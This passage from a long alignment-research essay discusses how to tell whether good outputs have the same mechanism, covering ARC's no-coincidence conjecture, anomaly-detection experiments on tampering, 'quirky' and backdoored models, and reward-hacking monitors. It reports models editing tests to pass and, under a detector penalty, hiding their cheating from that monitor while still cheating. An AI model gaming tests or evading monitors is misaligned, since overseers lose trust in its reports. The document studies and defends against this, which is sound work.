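| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, every output is like a coin toss and takes 1 bit to encode. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so noticing the gate reduces the bits needed for each TRUE output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to about 0.78. This improvement barely justifies the added explanation. The last observation is that the bottom half computes exactly the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE, and therefore so is the output.

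This circuit is also an instance of "A or B", where A is the top half and B is the bottom half. The output is TRUE because of A for some inputs and because of B for others, and we can find out which by running A, so there is a perfect discriminator. There is also a better argument that unites the two cases, because B is the opposite of A. Christiano presents a discriminator and a unifying argument as alternatives in his question, but this circuit has both.

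The conflict disappears once we say which fact we are explaining. There are two mechanisms when we ask why the output is TRUE for one particular input, but a single explanation, which needs both halves, when we ask why it is TRUE for every input.

A discriminator therefore can't show by itself that two mechanisms are different. We can easily tell primes that end in 7 from other primes, yet both pass the Fermat test for the same reason. The owner can just as easily tell nights with an old drill from nights with a new one. Christiano conjectured that distinct mechanisms can be told apart, but not the converse. To use his question as a rule for counting explanations, we have to look for an argument that unites them first, and use the discriminator only to find out whether anyone can detect the difference that remains.

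Surprise accounting helps decide how finely to divide an explanation, which the leave-out test could not do. Suppose the camera and the pressure plate agree on 1,000 nights, with the diamond at a different angle each time, and each agreement would carry 1 bit of surprise if it happened by chance. An explanation with a separate 1-bit entry for every angle takes 1,000 bits to state, so it is no better than no explanation. If the single statement that one stone affects both instruments at any angle takes 20 bits and leaves no surprise unexplained, it is far better. "Diamond-like signals reach both instruments" might take even fewer bits to state, but it only restates the agreement and leaves all 1,000 bits unexplained.

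It works less well with a glass fake of the right weight, because a description broad enough to cover the fake explains the agreement just as well and is about as simple.

Carmichael numbers show that one argument can cover two cases without giving them the same explanation. The rule that p − 1 must divide n − 1 for every prime factor p applies to both primes and 561. For a prime, the rule holds automatically. For 561, it requires 560 to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, and therefore by 80. Only one even number in 40 is divisible by 80, so as a rough estimate the rule leaves log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, to chance, and counting those bits distinguishes the mechanism for 561 from the one for primes.

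All these bit counts depend on what we treat as normal. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit only if we assume that AND and OR were equally likely. If one gate in four were an OR, it would add 2. For the toy circuit, Hilton could check that 23 bits was the right place to stop, because he had built the circuit by copying the top half and negating it. More generally, he suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A lookup table is good enough when no other explanation has a lower total, as may happen with a network that has memorised a list of facts.

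### A hard case from cryptography

Cryptography offers a possible example of two mechanisms that no fast test can tell apart. A number is a square modulo a prime p if it leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by p. Let N be the product of two different odd primes, and let a be an integer that shares no prime factor with N. Each of the two primes gets a value of +1 if a is a square modulo that prime, and −1 if it isn't. The product of the two values is the Jacobi symbol of a and N, which can be computed quickly without knowing the primes.

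The symbol can be +1 because a is a square modulo both primes, or because it is a square modulo neither. For N = 15, the symbol is +1 for 4, which is a square modulo both 3 and 5, and also for 2, which is a square modulo neither. As Lindstrøm and Chalkias explain, a symbol of +1 shows only that a is a non-square modulo an even number of the primes. When N is large and its factors are secret, cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart, and they build encryption schemes on that assumption.

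Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on how we set up the problem. If N is fixed and built into the circuit, a discriminator exists, because someone could write the two primes into it. That discriminator would take about as many bits as N, so it would satisfy even Christiano's stronger version. Finding it would mean factoring N, which is the difficulty on Benton's second reading. If N is part of the input, one discriminator has to work for every N, and nobody knows of one that does.

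A defender could still argue that these are not two mechanisms. We can explain why about half of all numbers have the symbol +1 by adding the quarter that are squares modulo both primes to the quarter that are squares modulo neither. Or we can say that the product of two random signs is a random sign, which is +1 half the time. The second explanation is shorter and doesn't depend on the two cases. But it explains only the overall frequency, and someone who asks why this particular a gave +1 may still want to know which case it was.

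### Whether an undetectable difference is a difference

One could go further and count two mechanisms as the same whenever no efficient test can tell them apart, which would make the conjecture true by definition. The scrambled circuit gives this idea some appeal. If an observer can learn only a program's inputs and outputs from the finished code, the observer can't tell whether its maker started from two parts or one. The difference seems to lie in how the circuit was made.

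But a slow test can reveal a difference that a fast one misses. In the vault example, the slow test may be to open the door and look. Dividing n by every smaller number above 1 would separate primes from Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, even if no efficient test existed. This would take far too long for a number with hundreds of digits, which limits who can use the difference, but the number would still be either prime or composite.

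Even if we defined the two explanations as the same, the owner would still have no diamond. Christiano advises against excusing a predictor's tampering on the grounds that it can't tell tampering from success and so doesn't "know" it is tampering, at least while "knowledge" is so vague. People could use the word to excuse any alignment failure they don't understand, and a competent system might still disempower humanity without knowing it.

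Christiano does see a possible use for the idea. If researchers could define knowledge well enough, they might build a detector for any tampering the AI knows about, then check separately that the AI understands its situation. Being prime has little internal structure for a model to represent, but a robbery has many parts, and a model that predicts them mechanically may necessarily distinguish a robbery from a quiet night. Christiano offers this only as a vague illustration, but it suggests that tampering might be detectable even if the general conjecture is false.

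### The no-coincidence conjecture

In 2025 Eric Neyman proposed a more precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10, we would expect someone to be able to explain it.

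Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits from which we can always recover the input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n = 10, 2²⁰ inputs, a little over a million, end in ten zeros. If outputs behaved randomly, each of these inputs would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or roughly one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

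Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason of this kind that can be stated briefly. More exactly, there is an efficient verifier that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the verifier accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does.

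The 99 per cent is essential. With 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think that is false. The weaker version has to allow the verifier some mistakes. Some circuits leave the first n bits alone and scramble the rest with no visible pattern. Such a circuit has roughly a 37 per cent chance of having the property, so a verifier that must accept every circuit with the property may have to accept all circuits of this type.

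If the conjecture is true, surprising behaviour always has a reason that an efficient procedure can check. That would support the hope that explanations exist, but we still wouldn't know whether two inputs produce the same output for the same reason, or have a discriminator between them. The Alignment Research Center hopes to find a verifier that accepts advice because it describes a circuit's structure, but concedes that the conjecture as stated doesn't require this.

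Neyman had asked the more direct question in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). He wrote that one reason to want a mechanistic understanding of a circuit is to learn whether it accepts two inputs "for the same reason". The thesis studies algorithms that estimate how often a circuit accepts, given a list of arguments about it. It shows that, unless P = PP, no efficient algorithm of this kind can meet three natural requirements: its estimates stay between 0 and 1, combine linearly, and respect proofs. P = PP would make it easy to decide whether a circuit accepts more than half its inputs. This result doesn't rule out a formal test of "same reason", but anyone who builds one on such estimates has to give up either efficiency or one of the three requirements.

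### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended the no-coincidence conjecture but not settled it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, given a plausible extra assumption. If that assumption holds, proving the weak form would be enough to establish the stronger ones, and refuting a stronger form would count against the weak one.

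In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) brought the question closer to AI by replacing reversible circuits with neural networks whose weights are random. The coincidence they consider is that the network never gives an output whose values are all negative for any input in a chosen set. This is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, and in many networks they aren't. With the common activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the outputs for different inputs grow more alike with every layer.

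Dunbar and Aaronson found that the correlation between outputs shrinks exponentially with depth if the activation function is nonlinear and its average value on normally distributed inputs is zero. Otherwise the correlation doesn't vanish. The function tanh meets both conditions, and ReLU does after subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4. For most activation functions, the network's width must also grow exponentially with its depth, so this is an idealised setting. Dunbar and Aaronson do not claim to know whether the conjecture holds for these networks. If it is false, they write, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and that we should expect some inside AI models.

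A sceptical post, *refuting NCP*, takes the view that the principle should hold for many "squishy" (roughly, compressible) systems, but not in general. Even this view leaves some hope for the vault, since a trained predictor may be more compressible than an arbitrary circuit. Even if the conjecture is true, it may be impossible to prove. ARC expects that standard mathematics could neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out that some huge circuit has the property by pure chance.

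A long, unsuccessful search for counterexamples can be weak evidence that none exist, as AI recently showed. The Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps can be reversed, was on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list of important problems. Mathematicians had proved it under various restrictions, and computations had confirmed it in two dimensions for polynomials up to degree 100. In 2026 AI found a counterexample, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* discusses.

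Anyone could check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculation, because the conjecture is an exact statement. A search for indistinguishable mechanisms lacks that advantage. Nobody has published a proof of Christiano's conjecture or an accepted counterexample to it, and a counterexample proposed by an AI system would face the same dispute as the Jacobi symbol does. The system could show that no known test separates two cases, but people would still have to agree that the cases were two mechanisms.

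## What detection experiments show about different reasons

Since 2023, researchers have tested detectors meant to distinguish good readings that have different causes. To score a detector, they need to know the cause of each reading beforehand. In the experiments below, they know it because they built the cases or wrote the labelling rule. The experiments therefore test whether a detector can find a distinction that people have already drawn.

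### Redwood's four datasets

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research published four datasets for detection experiments in 2023. In each dataset, a language model reads texts and predicts several yes-or-no measurements for each one. When all the measurements for a case are positive, the case is a real positive if the true answer is yes and a fake positive if it is no. Each dataset has a trusted set and a broader, harder untrusted set, and only the untrusted set contains fake positives. A detector can learn from the texts, the measurements and which set each case belongs to, but not from the true answers in the untrusted set.

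| Dataset | Measurements | True answer | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A simulated vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | Whether the diamond is in the vault | Programs built only from easy templates |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would learn from three checks on a bank account | Whether the AI in the story made its profit target | Simply written stories from a smaller set of prompts |
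| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Whether the original text met the last condition on a list | Lists without changes designed to mimic those of the last condition |
| Function correctness | Five to ten tests of a short program | Whether the program is correct | Programs of at most four lines |

In all four datasets, the true answer depends on the outcome, not on how it came about. A story in which an AI hacks, forges documents or steals an identity to make its profit is still a real positive if the money is in the account. In one vault program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes it instead of the diamond. This is also a real positive because the diamond is safe, though for an unusual reason. Roger and colleagues therefore count explanations as Xu wanted to, accepting any reason for the outcome.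 The scoring data exclude tampering that is prepared but not used.

They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The simplest detectors either learn from the trusted set alone or use the predictor's own confidence that every measurement will be positive. Three better ones use a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input:

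- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagree. The hope is that it will also recognise tampering that fools every measurement.
- Dirtiness probing trains it to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the activations that shows whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set.

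On the vault data, these three and a fourth technique, exclusion fine-tuning, all beat the simple detectors. With a model of 350 million parameters, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues describe such results in one place as close to those of a probe trained on the true answers, and in another as well short of them. On the stories, the three kinds of probe beat the simple detectors but fell far short of the nearly perfect score from training on the true answers. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly, and some probes trained on the trusted set scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. The first two kinds of probe beat the simple detectors on text properties, but no technique did so on function correctness.

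The vault detectors did about as well on tricks that were not in their training data, so they had learned something more general than a list of tricks, though not necessarily anything about the diamond. Replacing Python's keywords and other common words with random letters hardly changed the scores, which suggested to Roger and colleagues that the models mostly used patterns unrelated to what they had already learned about code.

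### Rob the Robot

Exclusion fine-tuning is based on the idea that measurements normally agree because they share a cause. Roger and colleagues explain this with an imagined character, Rob the Robot, who understands exactly how the predictor works on trusted cases but knows nothing else. They show Rob how the predictor arrived at its first measurement in a new case and ask him to work out what it will predict for the second.

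If the diamond is in the vault, Rob finds the step in which the predictor computes that there is a diamond. He knows from the trusted cases that this step also determines the other measurements, so he expects them to be positive. If somebody has faked the shine, Rob sees the predictor reach a positive reading through unfamiliar steps, so he can't conclude anything about the hardness. Rob stands for an algorithm that nobody has written yet, perhaps one based on heuristic arguments. His method works only if the predictor computes something like "the diamond is there" once and uses the result for every measurement.

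Exclusion fine-tuning tries to get a similar result by ordinary training. Suppose there are two measurements, shine and hardness. Let d mean that the diamond is there, s that somebody has faked the shine, and h that somebody has faked the hardness. Both measurements are positive if

d or (s and h)

By the rules of logic, this is the same as

(d or s) and (d or h)

A predictor could work in either way and make the same forecasts. Exclusion fine-tuning trains it on all the data to forecast each measurement separately. It also trains the predictor to forecast whether all the measurements will be positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases in which they all are, since any of those might be fake.

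With the first wiring, the remaining cases need the link from d to the joint forecast, but not the link from "s and h". If training lets the unused link fade, the joint forecast becomes a diamond detector. With the second wiring, the separate forecasts need both "or" steps and the trusted cases need the "and". Nothing fades, so the technique fails. Rob could still succeed with the second wiring, because he would see which side of the "or" made the shine positive.

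The vault results don't confirm this account. Roger and colleagues left out the same cases but trained only the joint forecast, without the extra training on separate measurements. The score was 0.90, compared with 0.89 when the extra training was included. They concluded that the fading of unused links probably doesn't explain why the technique works.

### When the normal reason has no shared step

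The function-correctness data may not contain a shared cause. One program, for example, is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first one instead. It passes both of its tests because they check that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

A predictor can forecast these results by working through each test separately. It may check only whether the lines of code that a test runs contain a mistake, without considering whether the program is correct in general. In that case, a correct program passes all the tests for the same kind of reason as an incorrect one, because each test happens to come out right. Roger and colleagues label the two programs differently because one of them is wrong, but there may be no difference in mechanism for a detector to find. They say it is unclear whether this dataset has the kind of shared relationship that Rob needs. The poor results are also hard to interpret because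 the predictor was much worse at forecasting test results than at forecasting the vault's readings.

Roger and colleagues wanted honest and fake positives in the text-properties data to differ enough. The last condition on each list adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised film reference to a text. Other conditions can add similar things, which makes all the measurements positive even if the text doesn't meet the last condition. If another condition added exactly the same joy, the predictor would need only one extra step, "the last condition or this other one", and everything after it would be the same in both cases.

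Roger and colleagues used changes that resemble the originals without matching them, such as "excitement" in place of "expressions of joy", so that the predictor would have to represent different consequences and tampering would not be merely an "or" added to the normal computation. They thought real tampering would have this property and that more elaborate techniques might depend on it. They also warn that this part of their account may not make sense and say they had trouble explaining it in person.

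The researchers had decided how different the two causes should be before they tested their detectors. A good glass fake in front of a working camera seems closer to the case they tried to avoid, because nearly every step after the stone is the same. Success on text properties would be weak evidence that a detector could catch the fake.

### Alice and Bob

The research group EleutherAI ran a different kind of experiment with "quirky" language models, which answer truthfully when a question mentions Alice but follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. On addition questions that mention Bob, for example, the model adds one to the first digit of the sum, so it answers 36 for 12 + 14. A detector is trained only on Alice's cases and then has to flag Bob's.

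EleutherAI reported that a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 in the original version. But a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gave each character sixteen names. The trusted set used four of Alice's names and only the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test used twelve other names for each character and the hardest quarter. Detection became harder on most tasks, sometimes much harder, so the earlier detectors had probably relied partly on the names.

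The researchers built detectors by combining different kinds of information about the model with different ways of scoring how unusual a case is. Some detectors used the activations directly, while others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the final answer would change if one part of the network's activity were replaced. One scoring rule, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case is from the average of the trusted cases, relative to how much trusted cases normally vary. Another, the local outlier factor, checks whether a case lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. A third counts the features that are active in the new case but were never active in trusted ones.

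The table gives the average and best AUROC of detectors trained only on trusted cases, for seven of the ten tasks and both models.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
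| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Detectors did very well on arithmetic but were much less reliable on the other tasks. Some failures have simple explanations. Llama had not really learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was little to detect. In the science data, "true" was the right answer to over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" to over 99 per cent of the hard ones, which made honest test cases look unusual as well. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly on both. A low score doesn't show that a model uses one mechanism for both characters, because the detectors may have measured the wrong part of the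 model.

Cases where Alice and Bob give the same answer are some of the most useful, because a detector can't use the answer to tell them apart. On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.926 on these cases and 0.964 on cases where the two disagreed. It had access to the unlabelled test cases, which made its task easier. This is good evidence that a detector can use activations to distinguish two routes to the same output.

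It is less clear that there are two mechanisms. Bob's rule for addition could be a separate procedure or Alice's procedure with an extra step at the end. One could also describe a single mechanism that reads the name and applies that person's rule, much as Filan's day-50 model always checks the date and follows its plan. EleutherAI says only that Bob's strategy "plausibly corresponds to a single anomalous mode of operation". The researchers counted two because they trained the model to treat two groups of names differently.

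The activations don't settle the matter either, because they contain several distinctions at once. On the population task, EleutherAI found that the main direction of variation in one of Mistral's middle layers separated Alice's cases from Bob's. The second direction partly separated easy questions from hard ones, and true answers were also distinguishable from false ones in that layer. An early layer contained clear clusters that matched none of the researchers' categories. If the researchers had labelled hard questions as the anomaly, the middle layer would probably have supported a fairly good detector for them. They wanted the detector to ignore difficulty, but they could not get that preference from the activations.

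### Measuring whether two cases use the same mechanism

Keenan and colleagues tried to measure shared mechanisms more directly. They made many small random changes to a model's weights and recorded how each change affected the loss, a measure of error, on every case. If the losses on two cases rise and fall together, the cases depend on the weights in similar ways. A case whose loss doesn't move with the losses on trusted cases is suspicious. The researchers argue that this method measures exactly whether two cases "engage the same internal mechanisms".

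On EleutherAI's addition task, one version of the method separated Alice's cases from Bob's perfectly, although the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. It also detected backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that researchers train a model to show in response to a particular trigger. In one experiment, a model gave hostile replies when a user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The method scored 0.982 in that experiment, while four methods that read activations scored between 0.454 and 0.761.

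But the addition cases grouped by answer as well as by character, so Alice's "true" cases were separate from her "false" ones. We could count two mechanisms or four, depending on which of these differences matter. In an image classifier, cases grouped mainly by the class that the model predicted. Within a class, ordinary images and images that the researchers had altered to fool the model formed smaller groups. At the coarsest level, an ordinary image of an aeroplane can be closer to an altered image that the model calls an aeroplane than to an ordinary image of a frog.

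In one version of their method, Keenan and colleagues set the distance between any two cases with the same predicted class to infinity, so that the shared class can't make them look similar. They have a good reason, because a small change to the model's general preference for "aeroplane" affects every case the model classifies as an aeroplane, however it arrived at that answer. Still, the measure gives degrees of similarity at several levels, and the researchers decided which similarities to ignore.

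The choice of trusted cases also affects what the method treats as normal. In one experiment, the score of the best of three versions fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images. A different trigger barely changed the score. People using the method therefore need to be confident that the trusted outputs came from normal mechanisms, not just that they were correct.

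### Honest test passes and cheating

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) applied similar methods to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting how people measure success. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, they fine-tuned one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart. The classifier's average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples in a model's training data, including for mixtures it had not seen.

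The classifier's training labels recorded which version of the model had written a text, not whether the text contained cheating, so an honest answer from the version trained to hack would still be labeled as hacking. Wilhelm and colleagues partly made up for this by comparing the monitor's classifications with GPT-4o's labels for the answers. On models with some hacking in their training data, the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.760 to 0.961. So the monitor did, to some extent, track what GPT-4o labeled as cheating.

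Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems from Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, and labelled them individually. The model could rewrite its program up to twice after seeing the test results, and in one version of the task it could also edit the tests. GPT-5.4 judged most of the attempts, looking for signs such as altered tests or hard-coded answers. A second model agreed with the judge in 95.9 per cent of the cases it checked.

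The main detector combined the activations computed while the model wrote its program with simple features of the finished files. It scored 0.997 when comparing honest and cheating attempts at the same problem. A slower version, in which the model rereads the finished files, scored 0.998. But the simple features alone scored 0.985. Where the model could edit the tests, 98.2 per cent of the cheating attempts did so, which is often visible without looking inside the model. The prompt had also told the model to pass "by any means necessary". A milder prompt, which said only that the tests were read-only, produced no cheating in 160 attempts.

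Jiang and colleagues then changed the definition of cheating. Under one definition, any attempted shortcut counted. Under the other, the shortcut also had to succeed, so that the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. They trained detectors on each definition and scored them on both. These are the results for the slower version on problems with editable tests:

| Trained to find | AUROC for attempted shortcuts | AUROC for successful shortcuts |
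|---|---|---|
| Attempted shortcuts | 0.998 | 0.819 |
| Successful shortcuts | 0.133 | 0.927 |

A detector trained to find successful shortcuts usually ranked attempted ones below honest work, even when the researchers matched the number of training examples. The test data contained only 333 successful shortcuts of this kind, mostly from three problems, so the exact figures may not hold for other problems. The gap was much smaller when the model couldn't edit the tests.

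Both rows used the same attempts and the same model, and each definition produced a good detector for its own labels. A high score therefore shows that a detector can find the labelled difference, but not that the labels divide the mechanisms in the right place, because a different division may be just as easy to detect.

A high score also does not show that the detector responds to the cause of a good reading. Jiang and colleagues trained the model with a penalty from a detector that looked only at the words in its files. This detector's score fell from 0.96 at first to 0.14 by step 240, when it missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, most of which no longer contained comments. The model was still cheating, but it had stopped writing in the way that the detector flagged as cheating. A detector based on activations, which the researchers had not used in that training run, still flagged 96 per cent of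 the shortcuts. When the researchers applied a strong enough penalty from their own detector, cheating fell from 82–91 per cent of passing solutions to 1–5 per cent.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count shortcuts that fail. *HACKTRACE* counts them because training should discourage the attempt, even when it fails. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests, on the grounds that a program that fails has neither solved the task nor exploited the tests. Each rule suits its purpose, but a model that often tries to cheat and rarely succeeds could look bad under the first rule and fairly good under the second.

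A harder case is a program that contains a trick and also solves the problem. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the tests as reward hacking, even if the model's answer is correct. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) counts a program as a confirmed hack only if it contains a known trick, passes an evaluator that the trick can fool, and fails a stricter one. A trick found in the code may never run, it may have no effect, or the program may be correct without it. A program can also fail the stricter evaluator for unrelated reasons, so neither finding the trick nor failing that evaluator is enough by itself.

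All three conditions don't quite prove that the trick caused the pass, because a program could contain a trick that never runs and fail the stricter evaluator for some other reason. Researchers could check by removing only the trick and running the first evaluator again. But if the program is correct and the trick also works, it will pass either way, just as the camera shows a diamond whether or not the tamperer standing by has a recording ready.

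## Counting relative to a purpose, and doing without a general criterion

In these experiments, researchers chose what to count as cheating to suit their purposes. Some philosophers think every count of mechanisms depends on a purpose in this way. If they are right, whether two causal stories are one explanation or two always depends on what someone wants to use the count for.

### How interests enter the count

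The argument comes from a debate about natural kinds, which are categories, such as gold or a species of animal, that seem to follow real divisions in nature. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many kinds are clusters of properties held together by a mechanism. On a common reading of his theory, scientists should classify things by mechanism. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) gives the example of mental disorders. On this reading, if two kinds of mechanism turn out to produce schizophrenia, psychiatrists should split it into two disorders. If a single kind produces both major and minor depression, they should merge the two.

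Psychiatrists can follow this advice only if they can count the mechanisms first. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver argued that the facts alone do not determine the count, because convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

Boundaries are the easiest of these to illustrate. Craver wrote that without purposes "there is no principle for dividing the organism into working parts". De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* discusses multiple sclerosis, in which immune cells destroy the insulation around nerve fibres. We could say the mechanism starts when those cells attach to the insulation, or earlier, with whatever triggered them. We could say it ends with the faulty nerve signals, or with the bladder symptoms that follow. In the vault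 case, where we set the boundaries decides whether a robber's swap is part of the mechanism behind the picture.

Interests also affect which mechanism we use to classify cases. Onishi and Serpico mention HIV infection, where different initial causes can lead to the same cluster of symptoms. Someone trying to prevent infections has reason to sort cases by how people caught the virus, while a doctor treating the symptoms may not.

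The 2016 essay *In Response to Craver* proposes counting two mechanisms as one type whenever they have the same causal powers, whatever their parts. This rule is meant to avoid relying on interests, but the result depends on which powers we include, so we still have to decide which ones matter. If we include only the power to put a diamond on the screen tonight, the looped feed and the live camera are one type. They become two if we also include how the picture responds when somebody removes the diamond. But if we include every response, we also separate two live cameras, because one of them will cope better with dim light. In a passage the essay quotes, Craver similarly says that different underlying mechanisms are bound to respond differently to some intervention.

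### What the world settles once the purpose is fixed

This doesn't make the count arbitrary. Onishi and Serpico accept that nature has no ready-made classification until somebody specifies an interest, but whether a classification serves that interest depends on how the world is. If the owner wants to know whether the picture would change if the diamond disappeared, the loop and the live feed belong in different classes, whatever the owner prefers. A technician checking whether the screen works can correctly put them in the same class without contradicting the owner.

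De Canson's example of multiple sclerosis shows that researchers' interests can determine which of several nested groupings they use, but can't justify a contrived one. In the relapsing-remitting form, the body repairs some of the damaged nerve insulation, so symptoms partly ease between attacks. In the primary-progressive form, this repair never happens. Medical researchers treat the two forms as one disease when they contrast multiple sclerosis with something else, and as two when they contrast the forms with each other. De Canson sees no error in this. But they couldn't count multiple sclerosis and cardiovascular disease as one disease, because no single mechanism underlies exactly those conditions.

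This limit doesn't help the owner much. "A diamond-shaped signal reaches the screen" covers both live and looped feeds, and the description isn't contrived, since the same cable and screen operate in both. De Canson allows that a researcher might group multiple sclerosis with other autoimmune diseases when looking for a treatment for all of them. By the same reasoning, somebody could group the loop with the live feed. The owner's objection to that grouping has to come from the owner's purpose.

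A middle position would consider other agents' purposes as well as the owner's. Franklin-Hall, in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, proposes that natural kinds are the categories that best serve both us and a wide range of agents with other aims and abilities. In the vault, an insurer and a second burglar, like the owner, would want to tell true pictures from false ones, and few people would care about the make of the drill. However, the result depends on which agents we include, since a film crew that needs only footage of a diamond would have no use for the owner's distinction.

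### Whether the owner's concerns can supply the purpose

We could say that the owner's purpose is to separate tampering from honest success. That would determine which explanations count as the same, but only by putting the definition of tampering into the purpose.

It is better to say that the owner wants the readings to show whether the diamond is in the vault. This doesn't mention tampering, and it leads back to the test of dependence, which separates a looped feed from a repaired camera. So the definition need not be circular.

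The owner's concerns may still be too vague to settle every case. With the atom-for-atom replica, the answer depends on whether the owner wanted that particular stone or any stone exactly like it. A dealer might accept the replica, but someone who inherited the diamond might not. An owner who has never considered the question has no settled purpose that would answer it.

A precise purpose determines which distinction to look for, but we still need a way to locate it inside the predictor.

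Perhaps the owner could state the purpose without mentioning the diamond. Scientists use kinds to predict properties that nobody has checked yet. Onishi and Serpico describe the discovery of tiny gears on a young planthopper's legs, which synchronise the legs when the insect jumps. Someone who finds these gears in one insect can reasonably expect them in others of its kind, because such a complex feature is unlikely to be an accident. The owner might similarly want to group good readings that support the same further predictions, such as that the stone will scratch glass. This would exclude the glass fake and include the diamond that the nanobots rescued. But the trusted set contains no fakes, so it has no cases in which these predictions fail. A tamperer who can fool the camera may also be able to fool the later tests.

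### Whether anything could refute the definition

If people can choose the purpose, they may be tempted to adjust it whenever a case turns out badly. Kumar had a similar worry about ARC's proposal, which he called unfalsifiable. He suspected that it ruled out counterexamples by definition. He thought ARC had simply defined a predictor as knowing P if a mechanistic explanation of its outputs starts from P in its model of the world, and could then declare the problem solved by comparing explanations.

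Christiano replied that several steps could plainly fail, but he agreed that the approach also depends on a fuzzier claim. The claim is that the model doesn't know anything odd is happening if every small heuristic argument that explains the trusted forecasts also applies to a new input. The three tests he suggested address Kumar's point to different degrees.

One could look for a model that seems to us to know a difference that no heuristic argument captures. This search could produce a counterexample because it relies on our ordinary judgment about knowledge instead of ARC's definition, though a defender could dispute that judgment. A better answer to Kumar is to look for a tampering plan that no heuristic argument separates from normal behaviour, because such a case would be bad for the owner however anyone defined knowledge.

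Researchers could also try a finished method on real models, using both backdoors and distinctions that nobody planted. In one of Christiano's examples, a language model writes that a character screams, either because it represents her as scared or because it represents her as excited. Backdoors have the advantage that researchers can set the rules beforehand. Xu explained that the defender has to specify the defence before the attacker picks an input, so the defender can't change it after missing an attack.

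Backdoor tests could refute a method but perhaps not the definition, because here too people draw the distinction beforehand. The detectors Johnston and colleagues tried worked well only on some tasks, but they didn't use heuristic arguments, so their failures don't count against Christiano's claim. Christiano compared the situation to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge before anyone knows how the first went. I think this answers the charge that the approach is unfalsifiable in principle, but nobody can yet carry out the most informative test.

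### Agreement with a slow trusted model

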